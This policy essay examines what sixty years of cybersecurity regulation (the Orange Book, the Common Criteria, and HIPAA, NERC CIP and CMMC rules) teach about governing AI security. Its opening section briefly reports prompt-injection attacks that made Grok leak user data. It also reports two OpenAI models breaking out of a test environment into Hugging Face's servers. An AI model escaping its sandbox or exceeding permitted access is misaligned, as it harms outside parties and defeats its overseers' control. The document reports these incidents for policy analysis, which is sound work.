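# What cybersecurity policy teaches about governing AI security: requirements, certification, audit and incident reporting

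## What AI security means and why policy intervenes in security

Cybersecurity policy is the rules, product tests, certificates, insurance contracts and reporting duties that governments and industries use to try to get organisations to protect their computer systems. It is about sixty years old. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and companies have proposed applying the same tools to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the proposals are now law. They mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Which of these tools worked on ordinary computer systems, and which would work on AI?

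### Three problems under one name

People use "AI security" for three different problems: the theft of models and secrets from AI developers, the manipulation of AI systems, and attacks on outsiders by people using an AI system or by the system itself.

Theft matters because a trained model is, in practice, a set of files. These files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions on its use. Developers also hold designs and methods worth stealing. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential material on AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of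 Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The documents dealt with AI chip technology, and prosecutors said Ding wanted them for a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding stole documents rather than weights, but he did so as an employee, so a developer's defences have to cover its own staff as well as outsiders.

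Outsiders can also copy some of a model's capabilities without breaking into the developer's systems. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and securing the weights does not prevent it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were extracting capabilities from American models this way through millions of interactions. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and one of the three, described the campaigns as "industrial-scale".

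Manipulation changes what a model does without stealing it. The most common form is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it and the system follows the attacker's instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a web page that made the chatbot Grok leak users' chats and personal data. Grok was still leaking in August, two months after the researcher's warning. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in four different ways within ten days. By August, criminals were developing their own injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). An attacker can also poison the training data by planting examples that make the finished model misbehave.

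In the remaining problem, the victim may have no dealings with an AI developer. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach by means of an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). Such an attack does not need a criminal behind it either. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*).

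Some researchers would classify that last incident as a matter of AI safety. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use "safety" for preventing harm that a system does to its surroundings, and "security" for protecting the system itself from people who mean to exploit it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, likewise use "security" only for protecting an AI system's components from unauthorised access, use or tampering. By these definitions, the OpenAI incident was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. The wording has practical effects. Qi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which academics call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, and policymakers read the phrase narrowly and leave security out.

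Accidents and attacks differ in a way that matters for every tool of security policy. Engineers can estimate the rate of accidents from past records, but an attacker looks for the rare failure and triggers it on purpose. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may occur every time for someone who knows how to cause it. A clean record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of security.

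### Why firms spend too little on security

Frontier AI developers have good reasons to protect their systems without being told to. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the case against government intervention: the models are valuable property, a leak would hurt the company's reputation, and the leading companies have the money and expertise to defend themselves. Several developers have published security commitments without being legally required to.

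The standard argument for policy intervention is that a firm counts only its own losses, while its security failures also impose many costs on others, called externalities. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that, because of externalities, private firms may rationally invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society.

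Suppose, for example, that a breach has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost the firm 100 million dollars and outsiders 900 million. A control that costs 20 million a year would halve that chance. The firm's expected yearly loss would fall from 10 million to 5 million, so it declines to spend 20 million to save 5 million. Counting everybody, the expected loss would fall from 100 million to 50 million, so society would save 50 million by spending 20 million. The firm's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the 90 percent of the damage that falls on outsiders.

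On these figures, the control pays for itself once the firm bears 400 million of the billion in damage, because 5 percent of 400 million is 20 million, the cost of the control. A liability rule that moved a third of the outsiders' loss back onto the firm would be enough. The argument justifies only a limited amount of extra spending. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added outsiders' losses to a well-known model of security investment and found that they raise the socially best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected outside loss. Here that loss is 90 million a year, so the extra spending should be at most about 33 million.

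Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, brought this way of thinking to a wide audience of engineers in 2001 with *Why Information Security is Hard*. Anderson observed that some computer users would pay 100 dollars for software that protects their own machine, but hardly one dollar for software that stops criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure computers to air pollution. The 2001 paper's best evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. A comparison of four countries cannot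 rule out other causes, but it suggests that who pays for a failure can matter more than how much anyone spends on preventing it.

How strongly this applies to AI depends on the security problem. A developer loses much of its investment if a competitor steals its weights, so it has a strong private incentive to prevent that theft. It has much less to lose when an attacker uses its model to compromise a stranger's server. Even on theft, Mitch and colleagues doubt that commercial incentives are enough to protect against the intelligence services of large states, and add that companies in a race may see security as a delay their rivals are not accepting. They also concede that the argument has a gap, because AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent for a private company's security lapse seriously harming the public. No one has measured an equivalent of the example's 900 million for frontier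 AI.

Software companies also underinvest in security because buyers cannot judge how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to explain this. In Akerlof's example, 100 good cars are worth 3,000 dollars each, 100 bad ones, or "lemons", are worth 1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, 2,000 dollars. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, and the price drops to 1,000. Good cars disappear from the market even though some people would have paid what they were worth. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security cannot charge more for it if customers see no difference.

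Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, disputes the comparison because it holds that sellers of security know as little as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey shows ignorance among the companies that use the controls but, as the post admits, does not establish what the sellers know. Whether sellers know how good their products are matters for policy. If they do, a law can require them to disclose it, or an independent tester can find out. If nobody knows, better measurement has to come first, because a certificate would create unjustified confidence.

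Insurance and certificates are common remedies for these failures, but both can weaken the care they should encourage. If an insurer covers 90 million of the example firm's 100 million dollar loss, and charges the same premium with or without the control, the control saves the firm half a million dollars a year instead of 5 million. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging less to firms that have the control, provided it can tell which firms those are. Certificates can weaken care if holding one becomes a defence in itself. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, a textbook chapter by Anderson (2020), product evaluations by outside laboratories were supposed to make risks visible but came to serve as protection against legal blame, above all for government bodies and regulated firms such as banks.

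### The parts of a security regime

When governments or industries intervene in security, their arrangements have the same basic parts. Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in several American industries and found four elements in all of them: a lead body, a set of requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it.

The leading body may be a government agency or an industry association. The two may also share the role, with the association drafting the rules and the agency enforcing them. An agency has legal power but tends to update its rules slowly. An association knows the business better but may be more lenient with its members.

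Requirements come in three basic types, which most regimes mix. For a frontier developer's stored model weights, they might look like this:

| Type | What the rule fixes | Possible rule for model weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The measures and how to apply them | Encrypt the files; two named employees approve every copy | Firms may tick the boxes and stop thinking |
| Outcome-based | The result, with the means left to the firm | No single employee can remove the weights | Inspectors must judge whether the firm's plan is good enough |
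| Risk-informed | Protection in proportion to the threat | Stronger protection for models that could do more damage | Firms need the skill to assess their own risks |

A prescriptive rule is easiest to follow and check when the organisations it covers are similar. When they differ, the rule may not suit all of them. Mitch and colleagues note that a compulsory fence suits a chemical plant but not a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus.

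The least burdensome way to check compliance is self-attestation, in which an organisation signs a statement that it meets the requirements. This costs little, but Mitch and colleagues found it insufficient on its own. In an audit, someone outside the organisation, or independent within it, examines whether it meets the requirements. Regulators who cannot audit everyone may collect regular reports and pick some firms for spot checks. Automated monitoring, such as software that scans a network for known vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can use), runs more often than an inspector could visit, but finds only the kinds of problems it can scan for.

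Enforcement can take the form of fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or publicity. How well it deters violations depends on how often inspectors catch them. The firm in the example gains 15 million dollars a year by going without the control, since it avoids a cost of 20 million and forgoes a saving of 5 million. If inspectors caught every violator, a yearly fine above 15 million would be enough to make the firm adopt the control. If they catch one in two, the fine has to exceed 30 million. With self-attestation and no inspectors, violators are caught so rarely that hardly any fine is large enough.

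Audit, certification and assurance are easy to confuse. An audit is the activity of checking, for example, whether only the named employees can open the weight files. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, and is usually based on an audit or a test. Assurance is the evidence that gives customers, insurers or regulators grounds to rely on a claim about a system, and also the business of supplying that evidence. A company can pass a careful audit against a weak standard, and a certificate covers nothing that the standard leaves out. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* makes a related distinction between assurance, which concerns whether the system will work, and compliance, which concerns satisfying other people that it will.

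The gap between compliance and security makes it hard to say which policy tools have worked. Thousands of firms may adopt the measures a regime requires and still be about as easy to break into as before. Mitch and colleagues identified features associated with better compliance, but they reached no firm conclusion on which approaches produce the best security, because too little public data exists on how well the firms under each regime withstand attack.

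## 1967 to 2014: Government security grades for computer products

Through most of the 1960s the US military protected classified information on a computer by isolating the computer. Users submitted jobs on punched cards or tape, and operators ran them one after another. Marvin Schaefer, who worked on the later American grading scheme, recalls in his memoir *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that most people thought locked doors and background checks were protection enough. This was no longer enough once computers were time-shared. A time-shared computer switches rapidly between the programs of many users at distant terminals, so someone without a security clearance may be using the same computer as someone reading secret files.

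The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted one computer to handle both classified and unclassified missions, even with uncleared staff logged in, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner took part in this history. He worked on the Air Force's problem at MITRE, a government research contractor, worked for the computer maker Digital when he reviewed the Orange Book, and later ran a security programme at Microsoft.

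### The Ware report and the reference monitor

In October 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force on time-shared computers under Willis Ware of RAND. Its report, Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that nobody could yet build a system that safely held classified information while admitting uncleared users. It also said that buyers should not expect ordinary commercial software to do this, because its designers had not included security controls. Officials kept the report classified until October 1975, so most of the computer industry could not read it.

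The Air Force still wanted such a system. In 1972 it convened a panel led by two veterans of Ware's task force, Ted Glaser and James Anderson (not Ross Anderson). The panel estimated that doing without secure shared computers cost $100 million a year, and it proposed a design called the reference monitor. This part of the system has to check every attempt by a user or program to reach information, because an attacker will use any route that avoids it. It has to protect itself, or a hostile program could switch it off. And it has to be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that it met the first two requirements.

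Researchers at MITRE and elsewhere then worked out mathematically which rules the monitor should enforce. They distinguished discretionary security, in which a file's owner decides who may see it, from mandatory security, in which the system compares the file's classification with the user's clearance and the owner has no say. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) treats the Bell–LaPadula model as the standard example of this work. Under such a model, a clerk with no clearance cannot read a Secret file, and a program run by a cleared officer cannot copy the file to a place where the clerk could read it. The second rule matters because somebody may have tampered with the program.

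An Air Force project to rebuild an existing operating system, Multics, around a reference monitor had run out of money by 1976. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, shifted the government's strategy toward relying on industry. Instead of commissioning secure systems, the government would publish criteria, grade the products that companies were already selling, and use its purchasing power to encourage companies to meet the criteria. According to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability*, the department thought it was paying high prices for secure computers because the market was too small, and it hoped that common standards would enlarge the market.

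### What the grades demanded

The criteria came out in August 1983 in an orange cover and became known as the Orange Book. The reissue, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), gives them three purposes: to tell manufacturers what to build, to give military buyers a standard for judging products, and to supply wording for purchase contracts. A centre at the NSA graded the products. This addressed the lemons problem by having an expert buyer test products on behalf of other buyers.

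Each grade combined security features with assurance that the features worked. The classes rose from D to A1:

| Class | Official name | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; the product had failed or had not undergone evaluation |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Some system of access control |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Finer control over files and programs, and a record of who did what |
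| B1 | Labeled security protection | Classification labels and mandatory rules |
| B2 | Structured protection | A search for hidden channels that leak information, and severe penetration testing |
| B3 | Security domains | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core, with formal analysis |
| A1 | Verified design | Formal verification of the design |

C2 described a well-configured commercial system. Users had to log in, owners could decide who opened their files, and the system kept an audit log. The system also had to ensure that new files never contained data left over from deleted ones, a control called object reuse. B1 was a much bigger step for a commercial company, because the operating system had to label its data and enforce the military's rules about clearances, even if the customer had no secrets. A1 required a mathematical argument that the system's design, but not its program code,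 obeyed its security policy. Drafts had included a class A2 that covered the code, but the final version had only some remarks about the future in its place.

The grade also determined which classification levels a system could hold together. A B3 system, for example, could hold Confidential, Secret and Top Secret files, but not unclassified ones alongside them. The Department of Defense warned that an evaluation covered only the product, not its surroundings, and that officials still had to approve each installation for secret work, even if the product had a good grade.

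The centre's staff expected companies to pass at C2 quickly and then move on to higher grades. They regarded B2 and above as the interesting grades and assumed that customers would want them, so they called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels".

### Twenty evaluations in seven years

IBM was the first company to be surprised by its grade. A public draft of the criteria in May 1982 had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators graded it C1. The surviving documents give no reason, but Lipner recalls that discussion centred on object reuse, a control that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the control and received a C2. The requirement was in the text, so IBM had little to complain about. But the final criteria no longer listed example products, so companies and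 evaluators had to argue about what the words meant.

Evaluators and companies argued a great deal about what the criteria meant, and an online forum for them collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. The criteria required access control over "named objects", a phrase that was clear to the people who had worked together on the Air Force projects, but the evaluators had not been among them. People argued about whether a channel through which two programs exchange messages counted as a named object, and whether the rules on logging in applied to operators who stood in the machine room and could pick up the printouts. One contributor in 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Companies found the process for settling such questions opaque and one-sided.

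Paperwork grew in a similar way. The criteria required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, on the reasonable ground that they could not otherwise understand the product. Companies hired people to write these documents, which the companies' own programmers did not use. An evaluation could take two or three years, according to *Assurance and Sustainability*, and the product was always obsolete by the end. So the market stayed small and prices stayed high, which the scheme was meant to fix.

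Lipner's yearly figures for completed evaluations add up as follows:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | 13 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 20 | 56 |

These are counts of evaluations, and some products were evaluated several times. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above, Multics and SCOMP, a small secure system from Honeywell. Digital cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm that Walker had founded.

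In 1987 the government lowered its goal and adopted a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations increased, peaking at 17 in 1994, two years after the target date. Because evaluations took so long, the late peak may reflect a rush of products submitted near the deadline. Lipner thinks the policy worked more or less by default, because most companies put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation and an agency would have had trouble buying one that hadn't been through it.

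No such demand appeared for the features that distinguished the higher grades. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Even military users struggled with them. An email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee that justified the rules.

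The Orange Book failed to get highly secure systems onto the market, as Lipner bluntly says. It has a stronger claim to have brought basic controls into ordinary products, since most major companies sought a C2 grade and the features of that class, such as logins, file permissions and audit logs, are now common. But the spread of these features doesn't show that systems are secure, and no one knows whether companies would have added them anyway. Computers were being connected to networks during the same years, which gave companies a separate reason to add them.

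### The Common Criteria and the choice of laboratory

The NSA's centre evaluated only American products. Other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed on shared criteria called ITSEC, which the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares with the Orange Book. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In the late 1990s the governments replaced both schemes with one, the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation.

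The Orange Book's fixed bundles of requirements were well thought out but did not suit other kinds of product, as *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a retrospective blog post, points out. The Common Criteria addressed this by letting anyone write a protection profile, a list of security requirements for a class of product such as firewalls or smartcards. A company then writes a security target, which applies the requirements to its own product, and a laboratory tests the product against it. The result carries an evaluation assurance level from EAL1, which requires only tests of the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the claims set by the profile and the target, so a product can have a high level for a narrow set of claims.

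The Common Criteria also took from ITSEC a change in who arranges the test. The NSA had tested products at public expense for the government's own use. Under the Common Criteria, at all but the highest levels, the company that makes the product chooses a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it. This removed the queue at the NSA, but it gave laboratories a reason to please the companies, the same conflict of interest that arises when a firm pays its own auditor. Ross Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that companies shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. A British laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but none ever did. Rigour also varied by country. Germany had a reputation for being almost impossibly strict, and Spain and Hungary for being easy, but officials could not say so publicly without causing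 a diplomatic incident.

Companies could also influence the outcome by choosing what to leave out of the evaluation. They might submit the code that starts a device but exclude most of its operating system. European law gives special force to electronic signatures made with certified smartcards, but a smartcard has no screen and signs whatever the computer sends it. If a virus has taken over the computer, the card will put a valid signature on any document the virus sends. The profile's writers found that problem too hard and left it outside the evaluation. The Department of Defense had warned about this gap between product and system in 1985.

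Anderson argues that many buyers put up with this because they wanted legal protection more than security. If a criminal defeats a bank's certified device and a customer who has lost money sues, the bank can reply that it followed industry standards and that an approved laboratory had passed the device. If courts accept this defence, the certificate protects the bank even when the device is weak, so the bank has little reason to ask for a stricter test. The manufacturer does only what the laboratory requires, and laboratories compete to require less. Anderson calls the laboratory a "liability shield". The argument depends on courts treating certificates as evidence of care, and it is weaker for a buyer who bears the loss regardless.

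### The decision to stop grading operating systems

From the late 1990s, a growing industry of researchers looked for vulnerabilities in commercial products and demonstrated them in public. According to Lipner, their work made it evident that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He gives no figures and refers to a 2008 talk at the scheme's own conference. A fair comparison would be hard because widely used products attract both more evaluations and more attacks. But the members running the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, with all their design documents, had brought no benefit.

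The mathematics of testing suggests why. If a system has a single bug, the chance of missing it falls exponentially with testing, so if one year of tests leaves a one in ten chance of missing it, two years leave one in a hundred. Large systems have many bugs, some of which cause failures only very rarely. *Assurance and Sustainability* summarises studies which found that the chance of such a system failing on the *t*-th test falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so two years of testing leave half the failure rate of one year. As a rule of thumb, a system that is to run for a million hours between failures needs about a million hours of testing. No laboratory can test an operating system that much, and these figures cover only failures that happen by chance, not those an attacker looks for. Monthly updates add to the problem because the certificate applies to the version that the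 laboratory tested.

In March 2014 the American branch of the scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the core of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It would test only specified functions in future. By 2017 the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had concluded that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and in 2019 it stopped licensing laboratories and approving certificates.

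### The case for product testing, and the scheme today

Defenders of the testing argue that the alternative is to take the seller's word. In AFCEA's *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, an interview from the early years of the American scheme, an NSA deputy director named Jacobs maintained that nobody could have confidence in commercial products without competent independent testing. Jonathan Rolf, who recently retired as director of NIAP, told Daly (2026) that in many cases testers have found flaws and the company has removed them from the product. Rolf has an interest in the scheme's reputation, but his claim is plausible. It is also compatible with the critics' evidence, because a company can remove the flaws that testers find in an operating system and still leave enough others for an attacker.

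Testing has probably worked best on small products with a fixed purpose. Anderson, a critic of the Common Criteria, says they have had limited success with smartcards and similar devices, where industry rules or laws require companies to obtain a certificate. For a time, a committee drawn from European intelligence agencies also helped keep those evaluations rigorous, because the agencies knew how to attack smartcards and were harder to satisfy than laboratories that wanted more work from the manufacturers.

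The scheme has lasted longer than its critics expected. Its recognition arrangement, under which members accept one another's certificates, covered 26 countries when Lipner wrote and now covers 36, according to Rolf. Operating systems still go through the narrower form of evaluation. Microsoft (2025) updated a 251-page security target for Windows 11 and Windows Server in July 2025. Rolf estimates that keeping products certified costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, perhaps more than a million. This is a particular burden for mobile phone makers, who release a new product every six months.

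The European Union has built its own certification system on the Common Criteria. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set out three levels. At "basic", companies assess their own products and take responsibility for the result. "Substantial" adds a check of the security functions. "High" was meant for the smartcards and signature devices that the intelligence agencies' committee had overseen. The EU's Common Criteria scheme is now in place, but Rolf says that fitting it into the older mutual recognition arrangement was the main problem of his last three years at NIAP and is still unsolved. Without a solution, companies could again have to get the same product evaluated twice, as they did in the 1990s.

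Certifying cloud services is another unsolved problem, because providers change them continually and a laboratory has no fixed version to test. Rolf expects the same difficulty with AI, where certifiers are only beginning to work out which properties of a model they should assess. He hopes automated testing might eventually keep an assessment up to date as a system changes, but says it can't do so yet.

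### Lessons for AI testing

In 2025 the cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker drew on this history in a study for Microsoft about AI. Baker writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that, after sixty years, setting standards and testing products against them is still the closest thing to an answer to the problem of computer security, but has been "at best a partial success". He attributes its failures as much to politics and policy as to technology, and expects them to be informative about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

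Baker's study was one of eight that Microsoft commissioned, on fields from aviation to nuclear energy. In Microsoft's overview of the series, published under the same title, the experts agree that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo later. Baker says such choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. The overview contrasts aviation and medicines, where a product must pass strict tests before anyone may sell it, with cybersecurity, where tests may serve more to reveal risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft has a stake in that comparison, because it sells AI systems and would be subject to any strict regime. The Orange Book's record still gives the comparison some support, since its evaluators could withhold a grade and companies spent much of their effort on satisfying them.

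The same record supports Baker's point about early choices. In 1970 the Air Force wanted to keep uncleared users away from classified files on a shared mainframe. That goal shaped the requirements for every grade from B1 upwards. American evaluators were still grading commercial products against those requirements in 1998, when most computers were very different from that mainframe.

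## 1996 to 2026: Binding rules for critical industries, contractors and products

The Orange Book and the Common Criteria graded products, but a certified product gives little protection if its owner uses it carelessly. A hospital could install a certified operating system and still have all its staff share one password. Nuclear plants and firms that held military secrets had long faced security rules that covered the whole organisation. From 1996, American lawmakers and agencies extended such rules to hospitals, power companies, chemical plants, ordinary defence contractors and cloud providers. The European Union later applied such rules to whole sectors of its economy.

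The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues compares the American regimes. Its text counts seven of them, while its list of cases has eight:

| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Why firms take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | Government | No plant may run without a licence |
| NISP | Classified information held by contractors | Government | Condition of classified contracts |
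| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Government | Law |
| NERC CIP | The electricity grid | Industry drafts the rules, government approves them | Law since 2005 |
| CFATS | Dangerous chemicals | Government | Law until 2023 |
| DFARS clause | Sensitive but unclassified defence information | Government | Condition of defence contracts |
| FedRAMP | Government data in cloud services | Government | Condition of selling to federal agencies |
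| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Industry | The card industry's own rules |

The electricity and payment card industries wrote rules for themselves because one careless member can hurt all the others. Suppose ten power companies share a grid, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that brings the grid down. The shared risk is then about 10 percent. If one company cuts its spending and its risk rises to 10 percent, the shared risk rises to about 18 percent. The other nine can't offset this increase. Even if each of them halved its risk, the shared risk would still be about 14 percent.

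Chemical and nuclear regulation rests on the externality argument, since a release could harm many people outside the plant. The rules for government contractors have a simpler basis, because the government is setting conditions for anyone who handles its own data, and a firm that finds them too burdensome can give up that work.

### Electricity: voluntary rules gain legal force

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. NERC had no legal power over its members, and some did not fully follow the rules. NERC itself eventually asked Congress for that power, which Congress granted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the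 largest blackout in the grid's history.

Industry bodies rarely lobby for binding rules. This one did because electricity companies share a grid, so a company that already pays for protection gains when the law makes its neighbours pay too. The legal authority for the industry's security rules resulted from the two blackouts, which were accidents rather than attacks.

Those rules are the ten Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the industry still drafts and a federal regulator approves and can enforce. In 2019 Congress's auditors compared the standards with a leading standards organisation's recommended practices and found that they did not fully cover all of those practices. Mitch and colleagues take this as a sign that industries write more lenient rules than governments do. Some omissions might be reasonable for power equipment, so the comparison shows what the rules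 leave out but not how much protection the grid lost.

### Health care: a million organisations and 60 investigators

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) has by far the widest reach of these regimes. Its rules on patient information apply to more than a million organisations, from hospital chains and insurers to small medical practices. No single list of measures would suit all of them, so HIPAA sets some fixed rules and also requires each organisation to assess its own risks and choose suitable safeguards.

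In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. It seldom carried out formal audits, and generally did so only after a complaint or a reported breach. When it began to audit a sample of organisations without these triggers, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

The department never had the staff to follow this up. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. At one point it had only 60 investigators, each with about 17,000 organisations to cover. If each of them finished one full inspection a week, the department would inspect about 3,000 organisations a year, and each organisation could expect an inspection about once in 330 years. The example firm in the opening section gained $15 million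 a year by going without a control. At that inspection rate, the fine would have to be about $5 billion to outweigh the gain.

In practice the odds are less extreme, because investigators concentrate on organisations that have reported a breach or drawn complaints. That is a sensible use of 60 people, but it means most inspections come after patients' records have leaked. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

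Under HIPAA, as under the chemical and cloud regimes, regulators also reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. An organisation that fails a check usually has to write a plan with deadlines for closing the gaps. Such a plan may well improve security more than a fine would, but it does little to deter violations at organisations that no one inspects.

### Chemical plants: outcomes without a fixed method

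More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered sites that held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. These sites had to achieve 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, but could choose how. Each site assessed its own weaknesses and then wrote a security plan. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security reviewed the plan and often worked on it with the site's managers. A site that could not meet a requirement in the usual way could propose another way to meet it.

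This is the clearest American example of an outcome-based regime. People often recommend such rules because they age well, and the 18 outcomes did, but the guidance became outdated. A 2020 review found that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years and that some sites no longer found it relevant. A plant manager learns very little from an instruction to "secure computer systems," so in practice much of the rule's content was in the guidance, which officials needed to maintain as they would a detailed standard.

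The regime ended because Congress let its legal authority expire in 2023, not because of its design. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, still had its standards but could no longer make sites follow them.

### Defence contractors: from self-attestation to outside assessment, and back

American defence suppliers hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings. Officials call it controlled unclassified information. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires suppliers to protect it by meeting the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Compliance became mandatory in 2017, and at first the Defense Department took its suppliers' word that they were meeting the requirements.

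In 2019 the department's inspector general audited nine contractors and found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), poor management of known vulnerabilities and weak protection of sensitive information. Nine is a tiny sample of an industry with tens of thousands of suppliers, but later evidence also showed poor compliance. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites audits of 117 suppliers, reported in 2022, that found hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70 percent assessed themselves as compliant, but only 13 percent met the minimum.

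If each of the 117 audits covered all 110 requirements, auditors made almost 13,000 checks, and a few hundred failures would be a small share. The survey results are much worse, but a survey is weaker evidence than an inspection. Together, the audits and the survey are good evidence that suppliers overstated their compliance, but they don't reliably show by how much.

The department responded by rating its confidence in a supplier as low after a self-assessment, medium after officials had read the supplier's security plan and interviewed its staff, and high after an on-site inspection. In 2020 it set up a more ambitious programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Under the original plan, private assessors would have inspected most suppliers before they could win a contract.

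Suppliers objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who soon afterwards became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would in effect decide who could bid for government work, and that the government should make that decision itself. After about 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It kept the requirement for suppliers with more sensitive information and let the rest assess themselves.

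The rules then took years to complete. The proposed rule came out in December 2023, the final rule in October 2024, and the rule that put CMMC into contracts in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Phase I, which required self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II, with outside assessors, was due on 10 November 2026, more than seven years after the audit that had prompted it.

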